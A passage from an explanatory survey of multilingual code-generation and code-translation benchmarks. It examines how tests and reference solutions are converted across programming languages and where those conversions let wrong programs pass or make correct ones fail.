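Counting unsolved problems is a reasonable way to find tests that are too strict, but a fair problem may also go unsolved because it is hard. Petrukha and colleagues don't explain in the paper which models and how many attempts their count covers. The method also can't find tests that are too lenient. A Swift program that passes without being equivalent to the Python counts as a success, so the audit doesn't measure the rate of false passes.

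If all eight faulty problems found in the audit are effectively unsolvable, the highest possible score is about 95%.

SwiftEval consists of 28 problems that a software engineer wrote by hand for Swift. Petrukha and colleagues ran 44 models on it. GPT-4o scored 88.9%, close to its 90.3% on HumanEval in Python, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 40.0% on SwiftEval. This drop doesn't measure the harm from conversion, because the two benchmarks contain different problems. Of the 14,671 attempts that failed on SwiftEval, 12,518 didn't compile. Swift's compiler catches many mistakes before any test runs, leaving fewer incorrect programs that could pass by luck.

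### HumanEval-XL, and which parts language models translated

MultiPL-E translates by fixed rules, without a large language model (LLM), and the reserved word, the rounding and the tuples all result from those rules. Petrukha and colleagues are wrong about MultiPL-E when they write that the existing benchmarks came from "automatically translating Python-centric benchmarks with LLMs".

The description is partly right for HumanEval-XL, the other benchmark that they criticise in detail. Peng, Chai and Li (2024) built *HumanEval-XL* to test how well models write code from descriptions in languages other than English. They started with Multilingual HumanEval, a set of problems in 12 programming languages from the MBXP team, and used GPT-4 to translate the descriptions so that each was available in 23 natural languages, including English. The benchmark has 80 problems in every combination of languages,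 or 80 × 12 × 23 = 22,080 prompts.

To check a translation, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate it back into English and compared the result with the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity between texts. They kept translations that scored above 0.95 and discarded problems that repeatedly fell short. They also read a random sample and corrected it by hand. These checks cover only the descriptions, so they don't catch a faulty Swift signature, which then appears in every natural-language version of the problem.

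That seems to have happened on a large scale. Petrukha and colleagues found that 27% of HumanEval-XL's Swift problems use `AnyHashable` as the type of an input. This type can hold any value suitable as a dictionary key, such as a number or a piece of text. To add two `AnyHashable` values that contain integers, a function first has to convert them back to integers and handle the case where that fails. The problems also don't use Swift's optional values, so models have to return the text "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`.

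Since GPT-4 translated only the descriptions, the vague types probably came from Multilingual HumanEval. Cassano and colleagues noted in 2022 that MBXP used types such as `Object` and `Any` in Java and Scala. When they replaced every type in the TypeScript signatures with `Any`, Codex's pass@1 fell by 2.5 points. Nobody has measured the loss in Swift on HumanEval-XL, but it could well be larger, because TypeScript lets code do almost anything with a value of type `Any`, while Swift requires a conversion first.

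### One model on two translations of HumanEval

If two conversions of HumanEval preserve the same problems, a model should get similar scores on both. In *A Preliminary Study of Multilingual Code Language Models for Code Generation Task*, Dandamudi and Rodríguez-Pérez (2024) ran three sizes of PolyCoder, an open model trained on 12 programming languages, on MultiPL-E, which was converted automatically, and HumanEvalSynthesize, which was converted by hand. HumanEvalSynthesize is the part of HumanEvalPack in which a model writes a function from its description.

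The table gives pass@1 in per cent:

| Parameters | Benchmark | Python | JavaScript | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | MultiPL-E | 2.73 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| 160 million | HumanEvalSynthesize | 2.44 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 billion | MultiPL-E | 3.31 | 3.18 | 3.83 | 1.88 |
| 0.4 billion | HumanEvalSynthesize | 3.05 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 2.7 billion | MultiPL-E | 5.56 | 5.16 | 5.63 | 2.30 |
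| 2.7 billion | HumanEvalSynthesize | 6.10 | 2.44 | 1.22 | 3.05 |

The largest PolyCoder model did best in Java on MultiPL-E and worst in Java on HumanEvalSynthesize. Rust ranked last on MultiPL-E but second on HumanEvalSynthesize. The two benchmarks rank the three languages other than Python in nearly opposite order.

The scores are very low, though, so the order of the languages depends on a few problems. Every HumanEvalSynthesize score is a multiple of 1/164, which is consistent with a single attempt per problem. The largest model solved ten problems in Python, five in Rust, four in JavaScript and two in Java, so Rust came second by one problem.

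The Java gap is less likely to be due to chance. A model with a true pass rate of 5.63% would solve about nine of 164 problems, with a standard deviation of at most three, but PolyCoder solved two. The gap is also in the same direction at all three model sizes. MultiPL-E has only 158 problems in Java, and Dandamudi and Rodríguez-Pérez suggest that the different numbers of problems could account for some discrepancies, but the six missing problems can explain little of this gap. If PolyCoder had failed all six, its MultiPL-E score would have fallen only from 5.63% to about 5.4%.

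This doesn't prove that one of the Java conversions is faulty, because the two benchmarks ran in different evaluation software, which may format prompts or cut off a model's output differently. Dandamudi and Rodríguez-Pérez mention this as a possible cause. The Python scores offer a rough control, because both benchmarks use nearly the same Python problems. For the largest model, they differ by only 0.54 points, against 4.41 points in Java. So the cause is probably specific to Java, but it could be the prompt, the tests or the way the software runs Java programs. Looking at the seven or so problems that PolyCoder solved in only one version would have helped identify the cause.

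PolyCoder is also a poor choice for this experiment. Cassano and colleagues note that its builders warned it may not be suited to writing code from descriptions, because its training data didn't include natural-language text. A stronger model would have solved enough problems for a useful comparison.

### Do the conventions clash in HumanEval-X++?

In HumanEval-X++ (August 2026), Yuki and colleagues paired source programs from HumanEval-X with tests converted by MultiPL-E's rules. A faithful translation can therefore fail when the source program follows its own language's convention, such as writing binary numbers without the `0b` prefix in Java.

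Rust probably adds more clashes. It is the sixth source language in HumanEval-X++, although the original HumanEval-X paper describes only five. A set of Rust solutions in HumanEval-X's format is available on Hugging Face, but Yuki and colleagues don't specify whether they used these files. At least two of the 18 problems numbered 100 to 117 conflict with the Python tests:

- `rounded_avg` omits the prefix and always rounds halves down. For the inputs 560 and 851 it returns 705 in binary, where Python's and Java's rounding both give 706. When $n$ is greater than $m$, it also returns the text `"-1"`, where Python returns the number -1.
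- `reverse_delete` removes some letters from a string and checks whether the rest is a palindrome. Python returns the remaining string and a Boolean, such as `("bcd", False)`. The Rust solution returns two strings, `"bcd"` and `"False"`.

In a typed target language, the declaration for `reverse_delete` can specify a Boolean, which may lead the model to convert the text to one. Ruby declarations have no types, so a faithful Ruby translation returns the text `"False"` and fails.

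Yuki and colleagues describe the converted tests as having "comparable problem semantics across languages" but don't discuss the difference in conventions. They also don't report running the source programs on the converted tests.

Their results give some idea of how much this could matter. They left out translation from a language into itself, but their results table includes a score for Rust to Rust. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model passed 80.6% of these problems (125 of 155) before their training and 83.9% (130 of 155) after it. A model could do most of this task by copying the source program, yet before the training the model did only slightly better than it did from Java to Rust (79.4%).

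Clashing conventions may explain some of the 25 to 30 failures, but not necessarily most of them. The Rust solutions on Hugging Face use 32-bit integers, while the Rust record at blob42.xyz uses `isize`, so a copied body may not compile under the new declaration. The model may also have made ordinary mistakes.

The problem seems smaller for some source languages, judging by the scores for translation into Python. From Java to Python, the untrained model passed 95.6%, or 153 of 160 problems, so at most seven Java source programs can have caused a failure through a clash. From Rust to Python it passed 88.1%, so the limit is 19. Both limits assume that the model translated the source program rather than recalling a solution. Petrukha and colleagues cite an estimate that two well-known training sets overlap with HumanEval by 8–18%. A model that remembers the Python solution to `rounded_avg` can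 reproduce it and pass while ignoring the Java source program's convention.

Yuki and colleagues could already run the source programs on the converted tests, because all six source languages are also among the 25 target languages. Some programs would need a small adapter for function names and number types.

They took this precaution elsewhere. When they built their training data, they accepted a source program only if it passed the converted tests. Before using CodeScope, another translation benchmark, they ran its reference solutions and removed every task with an inconsistent result, which reduced the set from 5,382 examples to 5,317.

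## MBXP and CruxEval-X: solutions written by models and kept if they pass

A benchmark that tests translation from Java to Ruby needs Java programs. MultiPL-E has none, and Zheng and colleagues wrote the ones in HumanEval-X by hand. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) had a language model write many programs for each problem and kept ones that passed the problem's tests.

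*CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to another set of Python functions, translating them into 18 languages. This took about $60 in OpenAI fees and about 72 hours on one graphics processor. According to the paper, human annotators for another multilingual benchmark cost $12,000.

Both projects use their tests first to decide which programs enter the benchmark as correct, and then to score the models evaluated on it.

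### How MBXP gets its solutions

Athiwaratkun and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs built MBXP from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. They used fixed rules to convert the signatures, descriptions and tests, much as in MultiPL-E. The data's web page, Amazon Science's *MxEval*, lists 13 languages, including Python, and 974 Python problems.

A 13-billion-parameter model then wrote 100 programs for each problem, 1,000 more for each problem without a solution, and 10,000 for each one still unsolved after that. Some prompts contained only the converted problem, and others also included MBPP's Python solution for the model to translate. This produced solutions for 96% of the JavaScript problems and 93% of those in Java and PHP.

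The release notes in Amazon Science's *mxeval*, the project's code repository, give slightly different numbers for the solutions that Amazon later published:

| Language | Problems | With a solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 968 | 967 | 99.9% |
| Python | 974 | 960 | 98.6% |
| PHP | 966 | 950 | 98.3% |
| JavaScript | 966 | 938 | 97.1% |
| C++ | 848 | 773 | 91.2% |
| Java | 966 | 874 | 90.5% |
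| Kotlin | 966 | 796 | 82.4% |
| Ruby | 966 | 784 | 81.2% |
| C# | 968 | 725 | 74.9% |

Even Python lacks 14 solutions, although MBPP comes with a solution for every problem. The notes don't explain why.

A high share isn't necessarily a good sign, because more attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose that one attempt produces a correct program with probability $p$ and a wrong program that passes with probability $w$. If the builders keep the first program that passes, the chance that it is wrong is

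$$\frac{w}{p+w}$$

On an easy problem with $p = 0.5$ and $w = 0.01$, that is about 2%. On a hard one with $p = 0.00001$ and $w = 0.0002$, it is 95%, and 10,000 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one passing program. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why solutions from the last round are the most suspect. Athiwaratkun and colleagues don't report how many solutions came from each round.

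MBXP's prompts make this worse. In the problems the paper prints in full, the three examples in the description are also the three tests, so a program that only returned three stored answers would pass.

### The assumption that tests are necessary and sufficient

In an appendix, Athiwaratkun and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the tests as "necessary and sufficient conditions" for correctness. This means that a program passes if and only if it is correct, so there are no false passes ($a = 0$ in the earlier formula) and no false failures ($b = 0$). They add that the assumption may not hold if the original tests aren't thorough. MBPP has only three tests per problem, and according to its dataset card, its builders checked only a subset of the data by hand.

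Correct programs could fail some of the original tests. Two months after the first release, Amazon corrected the tests of 47 problems in C#, TypeScript and Go, about 5% of the set. The conversion software had run the Python solutions and recorded their inputs, but some solutions change their input while they run. For example, a function that removes the last item from a list and returns it gives 3 for `[1, 2, 3]`. If the software records the list only afterwards, the test uses `[1, 2]` as the input and 3 as the expected output, so a correct program fails because it returns 2.

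Human reviewers hadn't caught these faults. They read the converted descriptions, signatures and tests in Java and JavaScript, but the faults were in other languages. In the final round they found ambiguous descriptions, spelling mistakes and some wrong tests, nearly all of which came from MBPP itself. The paper doesn't mention any human review of the model-written solutions.

An outside team working for JetBrains, the company behind Kotlin, found more problems in the Kotlin version of Multilingual HumanEval, which comes from the same conversion software (Titov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024, *Kotlin ML Pack*). Many signatures used types so general that ordinary Kotlin methods, such as sorting, didn't work on them. One test rejected a reasonable program that returns the decimal part of a number, because its result was off by less than 10⁻⁸. Athiwaratkun and colleagues write that their tests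 allow for such differences in every language, but the one Kotlin test suite in their appendix, for a function that returns an integer, compares with a plain `!=`. The JetBrains team had an experienced Kotlin programmer rewrite all the solutions and tests, and a second programmer review them.

One way to reduce false passes is to run the original Python solution on new inputs and record the outputs as extra tests. Athiwaratkun and colleagues considered this but expected it to help only partly, because the Python solution may contain a mistake that the three tests don't catch. A translation would then have to reproduce the mistake to pass the new tests. They left the idea for future work.

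Their objection is sound for code generation. It matters little for translation from Python, because the translation should preserve the mistake anyway. But it applies again if the source program is a model-written solution that was accepted because it passed three tests.

### A wrong solution becomes a source program

A Kotlin program in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. The function `rightInsertion` takes a sorted list and a value, and should return the position where the value belongs, after any equal values already in the list, as Python's `bisect_right` does. The Kotlin program does a binary search, and if it finds the value, it returns the position of that value instead of a later one.

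| List | Value | Correct position | Kotlin program | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 4, 5]` | 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| `[1, 2, 4, 5]` | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| `[1, 2, 4, 5]` | 7 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| `[1, 2, 4, 5]` | 4 | 3 | 2 | No |

The program is wrong whenever the value is already in the list, and none of the three tests covers that case. Athiwaratkun and colleagues used it as one of three "correct" Kotlin examples in their prompts. Even line coverage would have helped here, because the tests never run the faulty line.

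Now suppose that a benchmark uses this Kotlin program as the source for translation into Ruby. One model copies the binary search faithfully, so its Ruby program returns 2 for the last row. Another notices the mistake and returns 3. The verdict depends on where the tests come from:

| Tests | Faithful translation | Corrected translation |
|---|---|---|
| The three original tests | Passes | Passes |
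| The same, plus the last row with the output of `bisect_right` | Fails | Passes |
| The same, plus the last row with the Kotlin program's output | Passes | Fails |

By the definition of semantic equivalence, only the faithful translation is right. Both translations pass the three original tests because those tests don't reveal the Kotlin program's mistake, which is also why the program got into the benchmark. Better tests based on Python would reject the faithful translation, even though it does what the task asked. Only tests recorded from the Kotlin program itself judge both translations correctly, but they also make its mistake part of the expected output.

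Athiwaratkun and colleagues used model-written Java and JavaScript programs as sources. Their 13-billion-parameter model's pass@1 in PHP rose from 19.1% to 46.5% with a Java solution in the prompt, and its pass@1 in Ruby rose from 5.9% to 15.9% with a JavaScript solution. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, they left the description in the prompt, so a model could correct a faulty source program or ignore it. The scores therefore show that a solution in another language helps a model pass the tests, but they don't measure how faithfully the model translated it.

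Translation into Kotlin and Ruby also worked better from JavaScript than from Python. Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute this to how compatible the languages are. But people wrote the Python solutions and a model wrote the JavaScript ones, which may explain part of the difference.

A translation can also depart from a source program that a person wrote. The Python function `find_Product` is supposed to multiply the non-repeated elements of a list. It sorts the list and skips any element equal to the one before it. For the first element, it looks at index -1, which in Python is the last element of the list. In `[5]`, that is the 5 itself, so the function skips it and returns 1. The PHP translation printed in the paper treats the first element separately and returns 5. This result fits the description better, but the translation isn't equivalent to the source. Both programs pass all three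 tests.

### CruxEval-X: translate, run, repair

CruxEval, the Python benchmark that Xu and colleagues started from, has 800 short functions with one test each. A model reads a function and either predicts its output for a given input or finds an input that produces a given output. To ask the same questions in other languages, Xu and colleagues translated the functions in three steps:

1. They worked out the types of each function's arguments and result from its test, then wrote the signature in the target language with MultiPL-E's rules.
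2. They converted the tests with an extended version of those rules and discarded the functions whose tests they couldn't convert.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated each function, and a script ran the result. If the translation failed, the model received its code and the error message and had one chance to repair it. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an open model, then had up to 50 rounds at the functions that were still unsolved, followed by another repair.

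Most of the extra rules handle differences between type systems. A Python list can mix numbers and text, but many typed languages expect all elements to have the same type. Xu and colleagues converted the numbers to text if the function still behaved the same way, and otherwise discarded the function, but they don't explain how they checked this. The conversion is harmless for a function that counts elements, but not for one that doubles them, because Python doubles the number 1 to 2 and the text `"1"` to `"11"`. If a test passed one function to another as an argument, they moved the first function into the body of the second.

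The conversion of tests cost at most 48 of the 800 functions, in Go, and none in seven of the languages. Translation was harder, as a selection of their results shows:

| Language | Tests converted | Passed after the first translation | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 800 | 634 | 743 |
| C++ | 800 | 549 | 733 |
| Go | 752 | 293 | 699 |
| Racket | 800 | 264 | 681 |
| D | 754 | 95 | 629 |

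Every language ended up with more than 600 functions, for a total of 12,660 excluding Python. But before the final step, only 333 functions had a passing translation in every language. GPT-4o, a stronger model, raised that number to 462, and Xu and colleagues finished another 38 by hand. They used these 500 functions for their experiments.

The paper also reports 19,000 tests. That is apparently 500 functions × 19 languages × 2 tasks, so each function still has just one input with one expected output.

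### What one test can support

Xu and colleagues write that passing the tests guarantees correctness. This is close to true for their own tasks. If the question is what a C++ function returns for a certain input, the answer is known because the function has run on that input, even if it disagrees with the Python function on other inputs.

This would matter if somebody used the same functions as a translation benchmark. One D function in the paper's appendix takes two strings and, if both are numeric, appends an altered copy of the second to the first. In its only test, the first string is empty, so the function returns that string unchanged. A translation that always returned its first argument would pass.

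The printed D translation probably isn't equivalent to the Python either. It uses D's `isNumeric`, which accepts a minus sign, while Python's `isnumeric` doesn't. Given the strings `"-1"` and `"9"`, the D function returns `"-10"`. If the Python original uses `isnumeric`, as the D code suggests, it returns `"-1"`.

Stored answers are less of a risk in CruxEval-X than in MBXP, since Xu and colleagues say that the translating models didn't see the tests. The repair step may be an exception, because a failed C++ `assert` normally prints the comparison that failed, so the error message could have shown the model both the input and the expected output.

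Their other quality checks don't address equivalence. They found that only 0.8% of the data overlapped with a large collection of code from GitHub. They also tested whether a model does better on functions it translated itself, by having three models each produce a C++ and a Racket version of the benchmark. They concluded that the method is fair because the ranking of the models stayed the same.

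The same experiment shows that passing translations aren't interchangeable, though. When DeepSeek-Coder 33B had to find inputs for the same 206 Racket functions, it scored 51.9% on the versions written by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 42.2% on those written by a smaller DeepSeek model. That is a difference of about 20 functions, even though every version had passed its test. A gap between two languages may therefore come partly from how a model happened to write the code, although this result doesn't prove that any version computes something different.

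### Which problems drop out

If no model-written program passes a problem's tests, the benchmark lacks a solution to translate from. Problems where languages differ most are probably the most likely to be missing solutions. For example, HumanEval's `rounded_avg` expects Python's `0b` prefix and its rounding of halves. If none of a model's Java attempts follows both conventions, the benchmark loses a good test of whether translators preserve meaning.

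Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Of the 800 functions, 798 had a passing translation in at least one of Lua, PHP, R, Ruby and JavaScript, but only 333 had one in all of them. Among the failures, they found difficulties specific to each language: Julia counts positions from 1, D has separate types for characters and strings, and dictionaries are awkward to compare in C#.

Xu and colleagues' final step favoured the easier functions. They used GPT-4o only on the 563 functions that already had passing translations in at least 16 languages. The other 237, which had failed in three or more, got no further attempts. They acknowledge that aligning 19 languages sacrifices features specific to one of them, but they don't count how many failures such features caused.

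The evidence from MBXP is weaker. The benchmark lacks C# solutions for 243 problems and a TypeScript solution for one, but a missing solution may only mean that the model was weak in that language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained their models on Python, Java and JavaScript, and found that the models sometimes wrote Python when prompted for Ruby.

Whole languages may have dropped out in the same way. Amazon published no solutions for Go, Perl, Scala or Swift. A copy of the project's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *amazon-science/mxeval* gives pass rates for sample programs in all 13 languages. The four missing languages have the lowest rates, from 29.4% in Swift to 43.0% in Scala.

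Neither paper compares the problems that dropped out with those that stayed, so the effect on scores is unknown. As a hypothetical example, suppose a benchmark has 90 straightforward problems and 10 that depend on differences between languages, and a model translates 95% of the first group correctly and 40% of the second. Its score on all 100 problems is 89.5%. If eight of the ten difficult problems drop out, its score rises to 93.8%.

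## PolyHumanEval: peer review and tests generated from metadata

PolyHumanEval has a solution to every problem in every language it covers, because people wrote them all. Tao and colleagues extended HumanEval's 164 problems to 14 languages, for a total of 2,296 solutions: Python, C++, C#, Dart, Go, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, PHP, Ruby, Rust, Scala, Swift and TypeScript. Peers reviewed the solutions, and all of them passed their tests.

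PolyHumanEval tests translation between any two of its 14 languages, or 182 ordered pairs. Each solution therefore has to agree with the 13 solutions to the same problem in the other languages, whereas HumanEvalPack's solutions only had to be correct in their own language.

To keep the tests the same across languages, Tao and colleagues wrote a metadata record for each problem by hand. It contains the function's signature in standard types, the test inputs and the expected outputs. A rule-based tool turns the record into a test program for each language.

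### From one record to three test programs

The record below shows how this works for `has_close_elements`, a problem that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. It is an illustration based on the paper's description, and Tao and colleagues' own format may differ. Its two tests are the examples from the problem description in the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face.

| Field | Value |
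|---|---|
| Name | `has_close_elements` |
| Arguments | `numbers`: list of 64-bit floating-point numbers; `threshold`: 64-bit floating-point number |
| Result | Boolean |
| Test 1 | `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` and `0.5` give false |
| Test 2 | `[1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0]` and `0.3` give true |

A tool of this kind looks up each standard type in a table for the target language and writes the signature. It then writes the values in that language's notation, adds the function call and picks an equality test. Test 1 could come out like this:

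| Language | Signature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool` | `assert has_close_elements([1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5) == False` |
| Java | `static boolean hasCloseElements(List<Double> numbers, double threshold)` | `if (hasCloseElements(new ArrayList<>(List.of(1.0, 2.0, 3.0)), 0.5) != false) throw new AssertionError();` |
| Rust | `fn has_close_elements(numbers: Vec<f64>, threshold: f64) -> bool` | `assert_eq!(false, has_close_elements(vec![1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5));` |

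The standard types already prevent the loss of precision seen in the `float` version of this problem. If the record specifies 64 bits, the C++ signature has to use `double`.

The tool still makes other decisions, such as how to build a Java list. It copies the values into an `ArrayList` because `List.of(...)` alone creates a list that can't be changed. A natural solution to this problem is to sort the numbers and compare neighbours. Without the copy, a Java program that sorts the list in place would stop with an error and fail the test, even though the same method works in Python.

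Some HumanEval problems don't fit a record with fixed types. `filter_integers` takes a list of values of any kind and returns only the integers, so its record needs a type for "anything", which Rust and Go handle very differently from Python. `rounded_avg` normally returns text but returns the number -1 if its arguments are in the wrong order. Unlike MultiPL-E, PolyHumanEval keeps all 164 problems in all 14 languages, so Tao and colleagues must have extended the standard types or altered some problems, but they don't say which.

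In Zheng and colleagues' HumanEval-X, the Java tests for `rounded_avg` expect 971 where the Python tests expect 970. PolyHumanEval rules out this mismatch by generating the tests for every language from a shared record, so both versions have to return the same number, with the same prefix or lack of one. Tao and colleagues might have kept Python's outputs or chosen new ones for all 14 languages. Either choice makes the versions agree with one another, but only keeping Python's outputs makes them agree with OpenAI's original too.

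Google Research's *BabelCode* uses the same principle and documents the intermediate steps in more detail. It converts a dataset into language-neutral records and writes every failed conversion to a file. It then generates signatures and test scripts, and logs the failures for each language. Each script prints one line per test, with the name of the error if the program crashed. A program passes only if every expected line is there and reads "PASSED", so one that quits early without an error fails. A test script that only checked for errors might accept it.

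In a variant of this approach, *Code2Bench* (2025) has a language model write the Java test program, which loads its inputs and expected outputs from a separate data file. The model can still get a type wrong, but it doesn't have to copy each expected value.

### What the test runs establish

Checking every pair of solutions directly would take 91 comparisons per problem, or 14,924 in total. Checking each solution against the shared record instead takes 2,296 runs. If the Java and Rust solutions both return the expected output for an input, they agree on that input.

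This also removes the ambiguity in TransCoder's computational accuracy metric. PolyHumanEval's reference solutions for a problem all give the same outputs on the test inputs, so it makes no difference whether a translation has to match the source program or a human-written function in the target language.

The runs also prove that the tests can be passed. MultiPL-E's builders couldn't check this because they had no reference solutions in the target languages. If a faulty rule in Tao and colleagues' tool had made the tests for a Swift problem impossible to pass, a correct Swift solution would have failed them, and someone would have had to investigate.

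Translation between JavaScript and TypeScript gives a rough check of how well the source programs fit the tests, because most JavaScript code is also valid TypeScript and a model can often translate by copying. CodeLlama-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, passed 162 of 164 problems (98.8%) in each direction. Clashing conventions can therefore have caused hardly any failures here, though they may explain some of the Rust-to-Rust failures that Yuki and colleagues had in HumanEval-X++.

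The runs establish nothing about other inputs. The HumanEval problem `special_factorial` multiplies together all the factorials from 1! to n!. HumanEval's tests use 1, 4, 5 and 7. For 7 the answer is 125,411,328,000, which is too large for a 32-bit integer but fits easily into 64 bits. Here is what happens beyond the tests if the Java solution uses `long`, Java's 64-bit type:

| n | Python | Java with `long` | In HumanEval's tests? |
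|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125,411,328,000 | 125,411,328,000 | Yes |
| 8 | 5,056,584,744,960,000 | 5,056,584,744,960,000 | No |
| 9 | 1,834,933,472,251,084,800,000 | 8,705,808,953,839,190,016 | No |

At 9, the Java program silently returns a wrong number because the product overflows. Swift's ordinary multiplication would stop with an error. Whether these solutions are equivalent depends on whether the domain $D$ includes 9, which can't be determined from a record with only a type and a few tests.

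Tao and colleagues describe PolyHumanEval's test cases only as "numerous". *TREAT* (2025) considered them limited in scope and added more from EvalPlus, but had to drop some because of type or overflow problems in Java.

One of their own experiments suggests that even a few generated tests are useful as a filter. They had CodeLlama-13B write 20,000 Python functions, each with five tests, and kept the 3,915 functions that passed. The model then translated these into Go, and the rule-based tool converted the tests. With one attempt per function, 2,407 translations passed, and with five attempts, the model produced a passing translation for 3,224. Tao and colleagues trained the model further on three versions of this data:

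| Training data | Python–Go pairs | Python to Go | Python to all 13 languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| All translations, unchecked | 3,915 | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Passing translations, one attempt | 2,407 | 62.2% | 70.0% |
| Passing translations, five attempts | 3,224 | 67.1% | 71.4% |

The unchecked data did not improve these averages, but a smaller set of translations that passed the tests did, so the tests must have removed many bad translations. It is unknown how many of the remaining 2,407 are fully equivalent to their Python sources.

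### What a reviewer can catch

A reviewer can find a difference that the tests miss. The literal Java translation of HumanEval's `solution` skips negative odd numbers, but it passes all of HumanEval's tests because they contain no negative numbers. A reviewer who knows both languages will see the fault and can ask for `% 2 != 0`. In `special_factorial`, a reviewer can notice the 64-bit limit and ask which values of n are allowed.

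Reviewers can also object to a program that gives the right answers by a different method. If the Python version compares every pair of numbers and the Go version sorts them first, their outputs may be identical, but the two programs no longer present the same translation task. Tests can't detect this difference unless the slower method runs out of time.

What a review catches depends on who does it and what they look for. A Rust programmer who knows little Python may check only that the Rust code solves the problem described. This would catch ordinary bugs but miss Python behavior that the description doesn't mention, such as `solution` returning 0 for an empty list.

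Tao and colleagues describe their review in less than a sentence. They don't report how many reviewers took part, what instructions the reviewers had, or whether the reviewers compared each solution with the Python version or only with the description. They also don't report how many errors the review found.

The order of the two checks also matters. If reviewers read the solutions after the tests had run, every remaining error they found was a false pass, and the number of these errors would have directly estimated how often HumanEval's tests accept a wrong program written by a person. If they read the solutions first, the tests would have measured how much the reviewers missed. Tao and colleagues had the data for one of these measurements but did not publish it.

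*Multilingual Multimodal Software Developer for Code Generation* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in somewhat more detail. Its benchmark, M²Eval, has 30 tasks in each of ten languages, and a model has to write code from both a diagram and text. Nine volunteers translated the Python versions into the other nine languages with help from language models, then checked by hand that variables were consistent and that inputs and outputs matched. They also translated the test cases, an average of nine per solution, so agreement between languages depends on their checking. PolyHumanEval's shared record makes translating the tests by hand unnecessary.

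If two people review the same solutions independently, their results also allow an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the method to count animals, and software engineers have applied it to code inspections. If the first reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, if one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, they have found 25 of an estimated 30 errors, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. That is doubtful here, because both reviewers are likely to find a crash and miss a rounding rule, in which case more errors would remain than estimated.

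### Equivalent programs can be unequally hard to translate

Even if all 14 versions of a problem are equivalent, some may be much harder for a model to translate than others. Tao and colleagues ran CodeLlama-13B on all 182 language pairs. It passed an average of 79.1% of the problems across the 13 target languages when the source program was in Go, and 66.9% when it was in Python, the lowest average for any source language. Python was the easiest target, averaging 86.0%, and Rust was the hardest, averaging 58.9%.

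Zheng and colleagues also found a large gap between translation directions in HumanEval-X, where clashing expected outputs could have caused a small part of it. Such clashes can't explain the gap in PolyHumanEval, because its languages share the same expected outputs. Tao and colleagues suggest that Python's compact constructions, such as list comprehensions, are hard for a model to follow, while Go programs use explicit loops and conditions.

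They tested this by having the model rewrite the Python programs in a plain, step-by-step style before translating them. The average rose from 66.9% to 69.7%, although it fell for some target languages, including Ruby and Scala. Translating into Go first and then into the target language raised the average to 71.3%. This second method had an advantage, because the intermediate programs had to pass the tests before the model translated them further.

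A source language's score therefore depends partly on how people wrote the solutions in it. A Python author who preferred loops could have written equally correct solutions that led to higher scores for translation from Python. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that handwritten benchmark code may not look like real developers' code.

### Multi-LCB: the same text for every language

Another way to keep tests identical is to avoid function calls. In many programming contests, a program reads its input as text and prints its answer, so the same input and output files can test a program in any language. *Multi-LCB* uses this format for LiveCodeBench's contest problems in all of PolyHumanEval's languages except Dart and Swift, twelve in total.

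LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three contest sites. Two of them, AtCoder and Codeforces, already use text input and output, and Multi-LCB runs their tests unchanged. The third, LeetCode, asks for a Python function. Its tests go through a converter, which writes a list as values separated by spaces. For a two-dimensional array, it first writes the number of rows. The input `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]` becomes three lines:

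| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | `2` |
| 2 | `1 2 3` |
| 3 | `4 5 6` |

The converter also rewrites the examples in the problem description, so the description shows the model the format. Programs run in a separate sandbox for each language, with no internet access and limits of 6 seconds per test and 4 GB of memory. A program has to pass every test, including the hidden ones.

With this format, nobody has to translate signatures or choose an equality test for each language. It still needs conventions, because Python prints `True` where Java prints `true`. Lists containing text would also need an extra rule, because under the rule for lists, `["new york", "paris"]` and `["new", "york", "paris"]` would become the same line.

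The model also has to write code that reads the input, which is easier in some languages than in others. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. A model that can solve a problem in TypeScript can nearly always solve it in JavaScript, so the gap probably comes from how its programs read their input or how the sandbox ran them.

The shared time limit doesn't seem to add much unfairness here, even though Python usually runs much more slowly than C++. The two models with the best averages scored 71.1% and 74.0% in Python, against 72.3% and 75.8% in C++.

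A manual inspection of about 500 Multi-LCB tasks found none in which a language's own features caused an inconsistency. If those tasks were a random sample and the inspectors missed nothing, the true share of such tasks is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The choice of problems probably explains this result more than the text format does. Contest problem setters know that people will answer in many languages, so they avoid depending on one language's rounding rule. LiveCodeBench had also already removed problems with several valid answers and problems that require building a particular data structure. HumanEval was written for Python only, and converting `rounded_avg` to text would not fix its rounding problem.

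Multi-LCB has no reference solutions in the twelve languages, so it tests code generation, not translation.

### ReCodeAgent: comparing assertions after translation

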